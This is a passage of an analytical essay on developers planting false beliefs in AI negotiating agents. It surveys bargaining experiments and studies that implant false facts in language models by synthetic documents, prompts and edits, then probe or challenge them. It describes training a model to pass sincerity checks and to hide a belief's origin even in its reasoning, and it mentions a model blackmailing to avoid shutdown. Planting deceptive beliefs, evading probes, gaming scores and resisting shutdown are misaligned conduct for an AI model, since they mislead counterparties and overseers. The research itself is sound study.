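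The surrogate goal improves the owner's average from −5.5 to −3 compared with what the agent would otherwise have done. Oesterheld also points out that this doesn't show the owner should choose it over a quite different strategy, such as refusing every demand and hoping that the rival gives up. One possible solution is to adopt the surrogate goal first and consider other commitments afterwards, when a failed attempt at toughness would do less damage.

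Progress on these questions has been slow. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports conceptual work, a benchmark under construction, and some early tests of whether models make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements. It describes very limited capacity as the bottleneck.

### Applying the test to A's belief

A safe Pareto improvement could reduce the losses from a clash between A and B. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* describes one that, under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, leaves neither side worse off than if it had conceded completely. If A demands 8 and B insists on 5, both now get nothing. With the improvement, A's side would get 5, B would get 2, and 3 units would be wasted. A would reject this because it expects 6 from the rival buyer, so its developer would have to accept on its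 behalf.

The developer would gladly do so, because planting the belief would bring 8 from every counterpart that conceded and 5 from every counterpart that didn't, so it could never do worse than an honest seller. B should therefore offer these terms only to a developer whose demands don't depend on them, which excludes one that invents a buyer because refusals now cost it little.

Some installed attitudes fail the strict test but still seem acceptable. If A would otherwise settle for 3 units, a resolve to refuse anything below 5 leaves B 2 units worse off. But B could adopt the same resolve, and the two would then agree on an even split. They could not do so if each believed it had a fallback worth 6. B can therefore accept A's resolve as a rule for both of them, though this defence relies on a shared idea of fairness, which safe Pareto improvements were designed not to need.

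A's planted belief in a fallback of 6 has neither defence. B loses 3 units because of it, and can learn who took them by reading the training record. The shop's rival, by contrast, averages 2.75 with or without the surrogate goal, so it has no reason to refuse even if it learns everything about the goal's origin.

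## How people respond to ignorance that was chosen

Whichever of the four views is right, a developer deciding whether to plant a belief has to predict how counterparts will respond, and knowing who gained from A's belief isn't enough to predict what B will do. The closest evidence comes from bargaining experiments that hold what a player knows fixed and vary how the player came to know it. Most of them are about ignorance rather than false belief, and the bargainers are people, usually students.

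### Offers made in the dark

Conrads and Irlenbusch ran an experiment with 592 participants in Cologne to test Schelling's remark that ignorance can be a strength. A proposer chose between two offers, and a responder accepted or rejected the chosen one. If the responder rejected it, both got nothing. The proposer's payoff depended only on the offer, but the responder's also depended on a random draw with even odds.

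| Offer | Proposer gets | Responder gets, if interests conflict | Responder gets, if interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| €6 offer | €6 | €1 | €5 |
| €4 offer | €4 | €5 | €1 |

The responder always knew the result of the draw. When the players' interests aligned, the €6 offer was better for both, and nearly everyone made it and accepted it. When their interests conflicted, the same offer was lopsided and left the responder with €1.

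The game had five versions. In the first, the experimenters told the proposer the result of the draw, and in the second they didn't. In the third, the proposer could find out for free by pressing a button, and the responder saw whether the proposer had pressed it. The fourth was the same, except that the button worked only half the time and the responder saw only whether the proposer ended up informed. In the fifth, the proposer could find out the result, but the responder never learned whether the proposer had.

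| What the responder knew about the proposer | Responders who would accept the lopsided offer | Proposers' average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Informed automatically | 11 of 16 (69%) | €5.19 |
| Kept ignorant | 15 of 16 (94%) | €5.69 |
| Chose to look | 14 of 35 (40%) | about €4.96 |
| Chose not to look | 7 of 12 (58%) | about €4.70 |
| Chose to look, and the button worked | 8 of 20 (40%) | €4.83 |
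| Ignorant, by choice or because the button failed | 21 of 31 (68%) | €5.20 |
| Nothing | 8 of 16 (50%) | about €4.84 |

The earnings cover both results of the draw. Those marked "about" come from applying the acceptance rates to the offers that proposers made.

Proposers whom the experimenters kept ignorant earned 50 cents more than those who knew, which supports Schelling's conjecture. Ignorance seems to help by changing what the responder thinks the proposer meant. This differs somewhat from Schelling's explanation, in which ignorance takes away the ability to retreat, because every proposer in this game makes a final offer and can't retreat anyway.

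Responders seemed to care how proposers came to be informed or ignorant, as well as what they knew. They accepted the lopsided offer 94% of the time from proposers who couldn't look and 58% of the time from those who chose not to. With so few responders, chance would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time. When proposers were informed, responders accepted the lopsided offer 69% of the time if the experimenters had supplied the information and 40% of the time if the proposer had asked for it. That difference is barely significant on a one-sided test that combines the third and fourth versions.

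Responders were somewhat more lenient towards deliberate ignorance than towards a knowingly lopsided offer, though Conrads and Irlenbusch had expected them to find the two equally hostile. The gap between the acceptance rates, 58% and 40%, is not significant by itself, but the experimenters also asked the 35 responders who faced an informed proposer what they would have done if the proposer hadn't looked. Fourteen had accepted the offer, and 21 said they would have accepted it in the hypothetical case, though no money depended on that answer.

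Some leniency makes sense if responders care about intentions. Of the 23 proposers who chose not to look, 12 said they would have made the lopsided offer even if they had known interests conflicted. One proposer admitted to staying ignorant "to have an excuse". Only 3 of the 35 who looked and found a conflict made the lopsided offer. Choosing ignorance therefore suggested a less fair-minded proposer, but less strongly than knowingly making the offer did.

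### Whether choosing ignorance pays

A proposer who finds that interests conflict can count on €4, because every responder was willing to accept the €4 offer in that case. The lopsided offer earns more only if responders accept it more than two-thirds of the time. They accepted it 58% of the time when the proposer had openly chosen ignorance, so that choice earned less than looking and then making the offer that suited the responder.

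As a group, responders roughly matched Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers by refusing just often enough to make the tactic unprofitable. This may be a coincidence, since one more acceptance among the 12 would have brought the rate to exactly two thirds.

The result changed when the button could fail. Responders then accepted the lopsided offer from ignorant proposers 68% of the time. Conrads and Irlenbusch conclude that strategic ignorance benefits proposers when responders can't be sure it was deliberate. Ignorant proposers earned €5.20 and informed ones €4.83, a statistically significant difference, but the acceptance rates explain little of it. At those rates, an ignorant proposer who always made the €6 offer could expect about €4.94, and an informed one who always made the offer that suited the responder could expect €4.86. The rest of the difference must come from chance pairings and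 from informed proposers who made lopsided offers. A safer conclusion is that doubt about intentions roughly cancelled the penalty for choosing ignorance.

The doubt was reasonable, because 18 of the 31 ignorant proposers whose interests conflicted with the responder's had pressed the button and been unlucky. An origin-sensitive B that can't always tell a planted belief from an honest mistake has the same problem, and developers who plant beliefs benefit from other people's honest mistakes.

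Proposers seem to have understood that ignorance would help them only if the responder could see they had chosen it. About a quarter chose it in the third and fourth versions, but only an eighth did in the fifth, where the responder couldn't see the choice. In the third version, 19 of the 23 proposers who stayed ignorant expected responders to accept the lopsided offer from them, and only 10 expected this if they had looked. Most of those who looked did not expect ignorance to help, and as a group they guessed that responders would accept the offer more often from a proposer who had looked.

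### Harm by choice and harm by dice

Other experiments remove the decision altogether. In Blount's 1995 ultimatum game, responders accepted low offers more readily from a random device than from a person. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher criticised the design in *Testing Theories of Fairness* (2000) because participants who faced human offers had to decide as both proposer and responder, while those who faced the device decided only as responders. In one condition, the experimenters also secretly made offers that participants thought came from other people.

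Falk and colleagues used a different game, with 112 students in Zurich. Two players started with 12 points each. The first could take up to 6 points from the second or give up to 6, and the experimenters tripled any gift. The second could then spend points to reward or punish the first, and each point of punishment took 3 from the first player. In one version the first player chose how much to take or give. In the other, an experimenter set the amount by rolling dice in front of the second player, using odds copied from people's choices in an earlier experiment.

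When first players chose to take 6 points, second players reduced their earnings by 8.09 points on average. When a dice roll determined that the first player would take 6 points, the average reduction was only 1.43. First players who chose to take 6 ended with an average of 9.91 points, less than the 11.12 they would have had from neither taking nor giving points. The second players paid to punish them even though the game was played only once, so they weren't protecting a reputation or trying to change their partner's behavior in a later round.

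This is strong evidence that people respond to the cause of a loss as well as its size. Cause isn't the only factor, because second players still punished some of the worst dice results. A planted belief falls between these two cases. A is as free of bad intentions as the dice, but its developer chose A knowing roughly what it would do.

### Choosing the odds and hiding the choice

Friehe and Utikal (2015), in *Intentions Undercover*, studied a choice closer to the developer's. Their 144 participants in Bonn played in pairs. The first player picked one of two urns, and a ball drawn from it decided how the pair would split 100 points. The kind urn gave an even split 90% of the time. The unkind urn had a 95% or 50% chance, depending on the session, of giving the first player 80 points and the second 20. Either urn could produce either split, so the second player couldn't tell from the result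 alone what the first had intended.

The first player could then give up 10 points to cut the chance that the second player would learn about the choice of urn from 80% to 20%. Finally, the second player could deduct points from the first, giving up one point for every six deducted.

Second players who saw only an 80–20 split deducted 12.54 points on average. They deducted more if they knew the split came from the unkind urn and less if they knew it came from the kind one. Concealment therefore protected first players with bad intentions and harmed those with good ones, just as B's suspicion harms an honest developer whose training record B can't read. When an attempt to hide the choice failed, second players usually punished the attempt as well.

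Even so, the punishment was far too mild to deter the unkind choice. More than a third of second players never punished. First players who openly picked the unkind urn averaged 74.83 points, against 58.31 for those who openly picked the kind one. Those who paid 10 points to hide the unkind choice averaged 65.83, so hiding it saved them only about one point of punishment. A developer facing these second players would still have gained from making the unkind choice, even though people resented it.

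### Ignorance that doesn't hurt the other side

None of these experiments let a player use ignorance to avoid having to adapt, which is how A's belief makes it hold out. *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) tested this with 254 participants in Copenhagen. Two players divided 100 points. The first made a demand, then the second did. Each got what they had demanded if the total was 100 or less, and otherwise both got nothing. A second player who sees a demand for 65 does best to ask for 35, but one who can't see the demand can't adapt to it, so the first player has to guess what the second will ask for.

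In the main version, the second player decided whether to see the first player's demand, and the first player learned of this decision before making the demand. First players asked for exactly 50 in 90% of cases when the second player had chosen not to look, and for 63 on average when the second player had chosen to look. Second players earned 46.3 points by not looking and 31.2 by looking.

Second players' ignorance worked as a commitment even though first players had every reason to know it was deliberate. This supports Schelling's view that a commitment can work even when it is fully public. But first players had to see the decision not to look. In a version where they couldn't, second players who chose not to look earned only 21.4 points, against 33.7 for those who looked.

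However, first players had little to resent. They averaged 46.1 points when the second player chose ignorance and 45.9 when the second player didn't. Ignorance led to an even split and prevented many failed deals, so the second player's gain didn't come out of the first player's earnings. The result therefore fits the first view no better than the fourth, on which B should accept an installed attitude that leaves it no worse off. Poulsen and Roos also never forced ignorance on the second player, so they couldn't compare chosen ignorance with innocent ignorance.

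At first, fewer than 40% of second players used the tactic of avoiding the information, but more than 85% did by the end of 15 rounds. Ignorance doesn't always help, though. Conrads and Irlenbusch cite experiments by Roth and Murnighan in which bargainers offered less to opponents who didn't know how much money there was to divide.

### When only one side can commit

A developer that can commit its agent by retraining it before a negotiation has an advantage over a counterpart that can't change itself. The counterpart might object more to never having had the chance to make such a commitment than to the commitment itself.

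In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 participants in Jena divide €12 over 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. A proposer offered a split, and if the two reached no deal, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, neither player could commit beforehand. In another, only the responder could announce a binding minimum before the offer. In a third, both could announce minimums at the same time.

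When only the responder can commit, they should in theory demand €10, since the proposer can't get more than €2 by refusing, but no responder did. Their minimums averaged about €6.40 across the two versions with commitment, and the most common minimum was exactly half. Proposers were bolder when neither side could commit, and a few repeatedly tried to keep €10 or more.

By the last rounds, responders earned about €2.30 more when only they could commit than in the version without commitment. Proposers earned roughly the same in both. As in Copenhagen, the responders' gain came from deals that would otherwise have failed.

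By the end, the rate of agreement did not differ significantly between the version in which only responders could commit and the one in which both players could. If proposers had strongly resented the one-sided arrangement, they might have rejected more deals. But this was a weak test of their tolerance, because responders who alone could commit asked for only about 34 cents more than those whose proposers could commit too.

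Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain this restraint. On their account, people who limit someone else's options expect a hostile response unless they leave that person a fair share. Inequality aversion alone doesn't explain why responders with the power to commit asked for less than proposers did in the ordinary game. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't show what would have happened if many responders had demanded €10.

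### From these experiments to a planted belief

Which view people act on seems to depend on how even the resulting split is. When a deliberate handicap leads to a roughly even split, people adjust to it and don't punish the person who chose it. When it gives that person a much larger share, many people refuse or punish, and how the handicap arose affects how many do. A planted belief that gets A 8 of 10 units falls in the second case, so the refusal view probably predicts human responses to it better than the present-belief view does. People would probably put up little resistance to a belief that only kept A from getting less than 5.

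People may also be less accepting of planted beliefs than the 58% acceptance rate for chosen ignorance suggests. In Cologne, a proposer who didn't look had an even chance of making an offer that was best for both players. A developer who invents a rival buyer knows that there isn't one and that the mistake will leave B worse off. If a training record showed this, the developer would more closely resemble the proposers who looked and then made the lopsided offer, which responders accepted 40% of the time. But B would be dealing with A, which means no harm, and people might be more forgiving of an agent that is itself mistaken.

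Refusal was also cheap for these students, since a responder who rejected the lopsided offer lost €1 and the proposer lost €6. A company might think harder before giving up a fifth of a valuable contract. The students' refusals also don't show that refusing was rational. A defender of the present-belief view can say that the responders paid to express their anger, and still advise B to take the 2 units.

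An AI counterpart might follow that advice, or it might have picked up human attitudes to unfairness from its training text. The experiment by Erdogan and colleagues described earlier doesn't settle which, because it changed what language models knew about each other's values. The Cologne design could easily be adapted to test this. An experimenter could show B the same A, with the same belief in a fallback of 6, in every trial. In some trials B would be told that the belief came from a buyer who had withdrawn, and in others that it came from documents the developer had commissioned. If B accepted the 8–2 split equally often in both cases, an open record would not hurt the developer, at least as long as A itself still believed in the buyer.

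## Whether a belief survives learning how it was formed

B can show A the training record. If A reads it and stops believing in the rival buyer, A will accept 5, which the planted belief prevented only until someone explained where the belief came from. If A keeps the belief, B is no worse off than before.

The record can change A's decision without making A drop the belief. Suppose A thinks a buyer will pay 6 with probability *p*, and A can't come back to B after walking away. Walking away is then worth 6*p* on average, so A refuses 5 only if *p* is above 5/6. If the record lowers A's confidence from certainty to, say, 80%, A will accept an even split.

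### Deciding to believe

In "Deciding to Believe" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that nobody can choose to believe something the way they can choose to raise an arm. To believe a claim is to take it to be true. Someone who could form beliefs at will would know that he could form them whether or not they were true. Looking back at such a belief, he would have to think both that it was true and that he held it only because he had decided to, regardless of its truth. Williams thought nobody could form a belief at will in full awareness and still regard it as a belief.

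Williams allowed that roundabout methods might work. His example is a man whose son has almost certainly drowned, and who might go to a hypnotist to be able to believe that the boy is alive. Williams thought such a project would tend to spread, because the death is connected to so much else the man knows, and the hypnotist would have to remove every reminder of it too.

Jon Elster, a social theorist, added in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) that someone who decides to believe something must also decide to forget having made that decision. Forgetting on purpose is hard, because trying to forget something keeps it in mind. Elster therefore thought the most efficient method would be a single process that produces the belief and erases the memory of having started the process. Parfit's dying man needs such a process because he has to forget the hypnotist.

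Training a language model comes close to Elster's process. A model doesn't normally remember its training as a series of events, so its developer has no memory to erase. Slocum and colleagues tested whether models could still identify what had been planted in them. Some models trained only on documents about one false claim could name its topic when asked what false information they had recently learned. But they named it about as often when asked what *true* information they had learned, so the topic was probably just prominent after training. The researchers then mixed in ordinary web pages and began each synthetic document with a marker the model was not trained to predict. After that, models could hardly ever identify the planted claim unaided. Asking them whether they held any surprising beliefs worked better, because the synthetic documents often called their claims surprising.

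Williams's argument applies most directly to an A that modified itself, since that A would have to hold a belief while knowing it had chosen the belief for profit. It applies less well if A's developer chose the belief. People often learn that a parent or a government wanted them to believe something, and coherently go on believing it. A can likewise think that its developer planted the belief for money and that the buyer happens to be real, though whether A should think so depends on its evidence.

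### What a bad origin shows

In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a man who believes that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and then discovers that somebody once slipped him a pill that causes this belief. The pill would have worked just as well if Napoleon had won. Joyce concludes that the man should suspend judgment until he finds independent evidence. The discovery removes the man's reason for holding the belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is false, since Napoleon did lose.

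A can use this argument to discount its own conviction, much as B did. Without the planted documents, A might have put the chance of a buyer at 0.2, as B did. If the developer would have commissioned the documents whether or not there was a buyer, A should return to 0.2. Walking away is then worth only 1.2 to A on average, so A should take 5. If the record shows that the developer made the buyer up, A should conclude that there isn't one.

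The main reply is that a belief with an unreliable origin may still have other support. A might have emails from the buyer, or know that goods like these usually attract several bids. If those reasons alone keep A's confidence above 5/6, A can read the whole record, accept all of it, and still reasonably refuse 5. The reply is correct, but it is little help to a developer who invented the buyer, because there will be little honest evidence that the buyer exists.

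But the developer can also plant the supporting evidence. Slocum and colleagues first write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background, corroboration and consequences, and then generate training documents from that description. One of their false claims is that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The description includes a named discoverer, an analysis of 14 million trades and a set of brain scans, all fictitious. A model that reviewed its reasons for this belief one at a time would find plenty of them, and would see the problem only if it noticed that they all came from the same description.

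A also has a reason to distrust B. Because B wants a better price, it would tell A that A's belief was planted whether or not it was, so B's bare assertion gives A as little evidence as A's conviction gave B. An agent that gave up every belief it was told had been planted would also lose true beliefs as easily as false ones. A well-designed negotiator should therefore resist such disclosures to some extent.

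### Planting false facts on purpose

Slocum and colleagues set out to measure how deeply language models hold planted beliefs. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that is now old, and planted 24 false facts in it, one at a time, by each of three methods:

1. *Prompting*. Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation), and the researchers kept whichever one worked best.
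2. *Mechanistic editing*. The researchers broke the story into single-sentence claims and used an algorithm called AlphaEdit to overwrite the matching associations inside the network.
3. *Synthetic document finetuning*. They trained the model on 40,000 generated documents about the fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Generating the documents for one fact cost about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model. Belief typically appeared with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so the several thousand in A's record could plausibly have produced the belief.

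The facts fell into four classes by how hard they would be to believe. Two of the classes depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its original training data ends.

| Class of false fact | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Professional bakers recommend baking cakes at 450°F |
| Subtle | 5 | Small children dream only in black and white |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | In August 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution |
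| Event after the cutoff | 5 | In December 2024, an uprising against the Assad regime failed |

The plausibility of the false version of a fact, measured by the probability the original model gave it, accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in how well the training worked, on most measures. Results for the last class make every method look more effective than it was. The researchers had picked surprising true events, such as the fall of Assad, so the false versions seemed likely to begin with and the model often chose them even before training.

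Slocum and colleagues tested whether models acted on the planted facts by giving them tasks where a fact was relevant but not mentioned. A model trained on the cake claim had to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompted models and models trained on documents used the false facts in tasks like these, except for some of the egregious facts. Mechanically edited models mostly did not use the false facts.

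*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a less encouraging result for anyone who wants to plant a commitment. Fine-tuning a model on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed its sentiment when it was asked about those subjects directly, but not its behaviour on downstream tasks. This may be because a recipe needs an oven temperature, so a model that believes a false one will use it, whereas a negative view of factory farming doesn't determine what to do about it. A's decision about an offer of 5 seems more like the recipe, because A has to compare the offer with a specific number. Neither group tested bargaining, so this is a guess.

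### Telling the model about its training

In their most relevant experiment, Slocum and colleagues warned the model in the system prompt, "You were just finetuned on something false." In the same prompt, they asked it to answer from common sense and first principles, and to say what it actually believed, not what it had been taught. They then asked an open-ended question about the planted fact, and Claude judged whether the model's answer fitted the false version or the true one.

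The warning only slightly weakened beliefs planted through documents. They held up across most classes of fact, and the exceptions were among the egregious ones. Beliefs planted by prompting weakened substantially, and mechanical edits also failed under pressure. After the warning, the prompted and edited models both answered correctly that Kansas voters had rejected the amendment, and the edited model's output added that it wasn't bound by any finetuning. The model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, and described this as verified information.

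The models learned of the decision to make them believe something and mostly went on believing it, which seems to count against Elster's condition. But the warning didn't identify *which* belief was false, and models trained in this way can rarely work that out for themselves, so many of them may have doubted the wrong thing or nothing in particular. B would tell A that the belief in question was the one about the rival buyer. B would also give the motive, which the warning left out: the developer planted the belief to get a better price.

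The researchers also varied how much they disclosed. In the mildest version, they only asked the model to scrutinise its knowledge. They then added that some of its recent answers had supported a false belief. In the strongest version, they also told it that training had made it believe something false, so it should question even its deepest convictions. More disclosure reduced the false belief a little in the models trained on documents and much more in the prompted ones.

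Other tests did direct the model to the claim. In one, the model answered a question about the planted fact, then researchers told it that the answer came from a different model with false beliefs and asked it to find the error. Models trained on documents usually couldn't, unless the fact was very implausible. The Kansas model raised a minor, confused objection about the resulting abortion ban and confirmed that the amendment had passed. A model that had learned that gravity falls with the cube of distance used this law to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when criticising a text. A model can therefore act on a belief in one setting and reject it in another, which makes it hard to say whether the model still holds the belief after disclosure.

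In another test, a second model argued against the planted fact over four turns of conversation. Models trained on documents generally kept their beliefs and often tried to persuade their opponent, while prompted models often conceded. The Kansas transcript shows a weakness in this test. The opponent never stated the real result and kept making the weak argument that such a narrow victory couldn't have had such immediate legal effects.

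Giving the model longer to think made almost no difference. The researchers planted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and consistent. They let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens (word fragments), after which it began repeating itself. It switched between the false and the true version in at most 10% of cases. When it did switch, it tended to move towards the truth if the planted fact was egregious and away from it if the fact was plausible. Slocum and colleagues think that current training may not reward models for questioning what they firmly believe, and that later training might. Systems that now spend hours on a task could be better at this, but these results don't show that they are.

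### Knowing about the method

A sophisticated AI would know that developers can plant beliefs, and might be suspicious of its own. Slocum and colleagues tried to produce such a model in two ways. They trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of a public article about synthetic document finetuning before planting false facts. With another set, they planted the facts first and then included the article in the prompt. Neither method changed how strongly the models believed the planted facts.

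They also put the disclosure into the training documents. Every document opened with a statement that it was synthetic and had been inserted to make language models believe something false. In a stronger version, the opening also listed which parts were false. These labels reduced belief only in the egregious facts. When asked directly, the models could identify the labelled documents as untrustworthy, but training on them still changed what the models believed.

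This result is strange by human standards. It is as if the man in Joyce's example had read and understood the label on the bottle, swallowed the pill and still acquired the belief. It doesn't quite refute Elster, because the warning was absent when the researchers later questioned the models, which may have retained the claim but not the warning. But it means a developer could plant a belief even if every page of the record stated the belief's origin.

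Telling models to pretend did prevent the belief from forming. The researchers trained models on conversations that began by calling the facts false and telling the model to *pretend* they were true. Once the instruction was removed, these models answered truthfully. The researchers think training had changed how the models played a role but not what they ordinarily believed. A developer who trains A to act as if there were a rival buyer may therefore only teach A to feign that belief, and B can detect the pretense.

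High stakes also help to separate pretence from belief. When acting on a false fact would have caused real harm, a model told to pretend abandoned the fact much more often than models trained on documents did, at least for subtle facts and events before the cutoff. B could run a similar test by asking A to make a decision that would be disastrous if no buyer existed.

### Showing the model contrary evidence

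Detailed evidence against the planted beliefs did weaken them. Slocum and colleagues gave models a simulated task in which a web search returned a full account of the true facts. Belief in the false version dropped substantially, far more than when the researchers told models to scrutinise themselves or pointed out contradictions. The same text had less effect in a system prompt, and an intermediate effect in user messages that presented it with varying degrees of authority.

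B shouldn't read too much into this result. The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, and a search result supporting the false fact moved the original model about as far from the truth as the true account had moved the trained models towards it. The models seem to have been deferring to whatever detailed source they were given. If A behaves the same way, B could get it to give up an accurate belief by showing it a convincing forgery, as well as a planted belief by showing it good evidence.

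Still, the result suggests that B may do more to change A's mind by presenting evidence that the rival buyer doesn't exist, such as a company register with no entry for it, than by explaining how A came to believe in it. Slocum and colleagues warn that anyone who deployed a model with planted beliefs would need to keep it away from detailed contrary evidence. A's developer could do this by filtering what counterparts can send.

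### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues also trained ordinary truth probes on 200 true and false statements unrelated to the planted facts, such as statements about which category a company or plant belongs to. When applied to the planted facts, the probes mostly classified the false version as true and the true version as false, for both prompting and document training, except for the most egregious facts.

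So these probes couldn't tell a prompted belief from a trained one, even though the model gave up prompted beliefs when questioned. If B used only a standard probe, it might think A's belief was firm when a single warning would have made A drop it. Applying the probes while the model read the warning about its training helped somewhat, because the readings then fell further for prompted beliefs than for trained ones.

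The researchers also ran a harder test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in it and added 20 facts they hadn't planted. They trained a linear probe to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each fact. They included planted true facts so that the probe couldn't succeed merely by recognising synthetic training data. The probe caught most of the planted falsehoods. But when the falsehoods had been planted through documents, it failed to distinguish the most plausible ones from genuine knowledge, including every event after the cutoff and three of the five before it.

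When the researchers left out the planted true facts, so that the probe could also use traces of synthetic data, it caught more of the events before the cutoff but still none after it. They caution that a detectable difference doesn't prove disbelief. Their probe had partly picked up whether a statement seemed normal or surprising, which probably reflects the breathless style of the synthetic documents.

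If a probe can't separate A's planted belief from its honest ones, B can't use it to detect the planting from the belief alone. Comparing a model with its earlier version can still provide clues, which *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes. The probe's failure may also mean that A has no inner sign that the most plausible facts were planted, whereas a person who looks hard at a suspicious memory sometimes finds that it feels wrong.

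### Beliefs that a developer can set in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning requires a new round of training for each fact. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this by training one model to believe whatever they wrote in a labelled slot in its prompt. They trained it on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in the slot before each document, so that the model learned to treat the slot's contents as background knowledge. They then filled the slot with facts the model had not been trained on.

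A developer could use this to give A a fallback of 6 for one counterpart and 7 for the next. The training record would contain thousands of unrelated falsehoods and nothing about a rival buyer, so B would also have to read the prompt.

On simple questions, the share of answers that followed an unseen false fact rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably raised these rates. Some answers also cited the prompt as their source. Excluding those, the rate was about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000. Most of this work used Qwen3-8B, a small model. A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, followed the facts about 90% of the time but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time, so it seems mostly to have been deferring to the prompt.

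These beliefs withstood challenge less well than beliefs instilled by training a model on documents about a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger asked the model about a false fact, then told it that reliable sources disagreed, and finally told it that authoritative references stated the opposite and that it should correct itself. The trained model maintained the false fact through both rebuttals in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

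The researchers added a stage of reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing its prompt. The model earned a reward only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its private reasoning. The share of beliefs that survived both rebuttals rose to 55%, but the model did slightly worse than before on questions premised on the true version of the fact.

Sutradhar and Roger warn that this extra training makes their own results harder to trust. One of their signs of belief was that the model didn't mention the prompt, and they had now rewarded it directly for that. The model may have come to believe the facts more deeply, or it may only have learned not to mention where they came from. In one failed run, the model reached a perfect belief score by almost ceasing to reason.

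A's developer has a much stronger motive to do the same thing. If the developer knows which questions and probes counterparts use to check that a belief is sincere and stable, it can reward A for passing them. B should then put more weight on tests the developer couldn't have trained against, and would want the record to show which ones those were.

The researchers also tested the model by decoding its activations into words, a test nobody had trained it to pass. Just after the original model read a false fact in the slot, the ten most likely words at each layer included an average of 0.53 words such as "false" or "wrong", compared with 0.01 after a true fact. The trained model averaged about 0.01 in both cases. But it had also become less responsive to false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, scoring around 0.3 compared with the original model's 1.74. A low score could therefore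 mean that the model accepts a particular fact, or that training has made it less sensitive to falsehoods in general.

It would be more useful to B if the reading predicted what happens when A is challenged. After reinforcement learning, the reading predicted this moderately well. Facts that produced more of these words were less likely to survive the two rebuttals (a rank correlation of −0.37). Before reinforcement learning, there was no relationship. B could try this on A before deciding whether to argue with it, but B would have to check that the method works on models like A.

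Sutradhar and Roger's results echo Williams's worry that planting one belief disturbs others. They asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original model gave these things less than a 1% chance of being real. Models trained on documents about a single false fact gave them 34% on average, though their confidence about things that do exist was unchanged. If A were trained to believe in one imaginary buyer, it might become too willing to believe in others, including any that B invents.

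### Which beliefs could still bind A

A's belief in a rival buyer should last, because it concerns a recent, private and unremarkable event and nothing in A's original training contradicts it. In these respects, it resembles the events after the cutoff, which were the easiest to plant and the hardest for probes to detect. A belief that A's machine will never wear out would be more like the egregious facts, and B could probably argue A out of it. A belief that exists only in an ordinary prompt would be the weakest, since one warning is often enough to remove it.

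One important difference is that A's fallback is a fact about A's own situation, while nearly all of the planted facts were about the outside world. Sutradhar and Roger did test some facts about a model's situation, in a scenario where the model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Telling the model through the slot that the setting was real didn't clearly change how often it used blackmail. They don't claim that the model believed these facts.

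Planting a belief can remain profitable even if disclosure often dislodges it. Suppose A keeps its belief with probability *s* after B has shown it the record. If A keeps the belief, B concedes 8, and otherwise they split evenly, so the developer averages 5 + 3*s*. If A kept its belief as often as the model that kept 47% of its beliefs through two rebuttals, the average would be 6.4, well above the 5 that an honest developer gets. Planting stops being profitable only if disclosure almost always works, or if A's wavering hurts the developer in some other way.

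But disclosure does reduce how much B loses by refusing. B can try to persuade A first and use the 5/8 rule only if persuasion fails. B loses 0.75 units on average each time it uses the rule, so with *s* at 0.47 the average loss across all planted beliefs is about 0.35. The accepting probability needed to deter the developer doesn't change, because the developer gets exactly 5 whenever A gives in. This strengthens the view that B should refuse deliberate distortions, provided B can talk to A.

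All of these estimates come from telling models how a belief was formed, without giving them a record they could check. A has no way of knowing whether a sentence in a prompt is true. A record it could check would show who ordered the documents, when, and for what purpose, which A needs to know to apply Joyce's argument to this belief in particular and not to all of its beliefs at once. A reasonable agent could therefore give up the belief after checking the record even if the sentence alone hadn't persuaded it, so these estimates may well understate the effect disclosure could have.

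They also suggest that A might misjudge the record. Slocum and colleagues asked models to rate how artificial the synthetic documents looked. The original Llama rated most of them highly artificial, but models trained on the documents rated them more realistic, and for some plausible facts even more realistic than real web pages. If B only gave A the documents about the rival buyer, A might take them as further evidence that the buyer exists. B would do better to start with the developer's order for the documents, but A would need a way to confirm that the order was genuine, and a developer who wants the belief to last has a reason not to provide one.

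## What a training history shows and how far it can be checked

B has the same difficulty as A. The developer's order for several thousand documents would settle where the belief came from, but the developer holds the files, and B has to know that the order is genuine and that nothing is missing. B might therefore try to work backwards from the finished model without relying on the developer.

### Recovering an edit from the finished model

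Working backwards is most successful with direct edits, which overwrite a single fact inside the network. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried it using only the edited model's weights, without the original weights or any hint about which fact had changed. Most of their edits used ROME, a method that adds a correction with a very simple mathematical form to one matrix (a large table of numbers) in the network.

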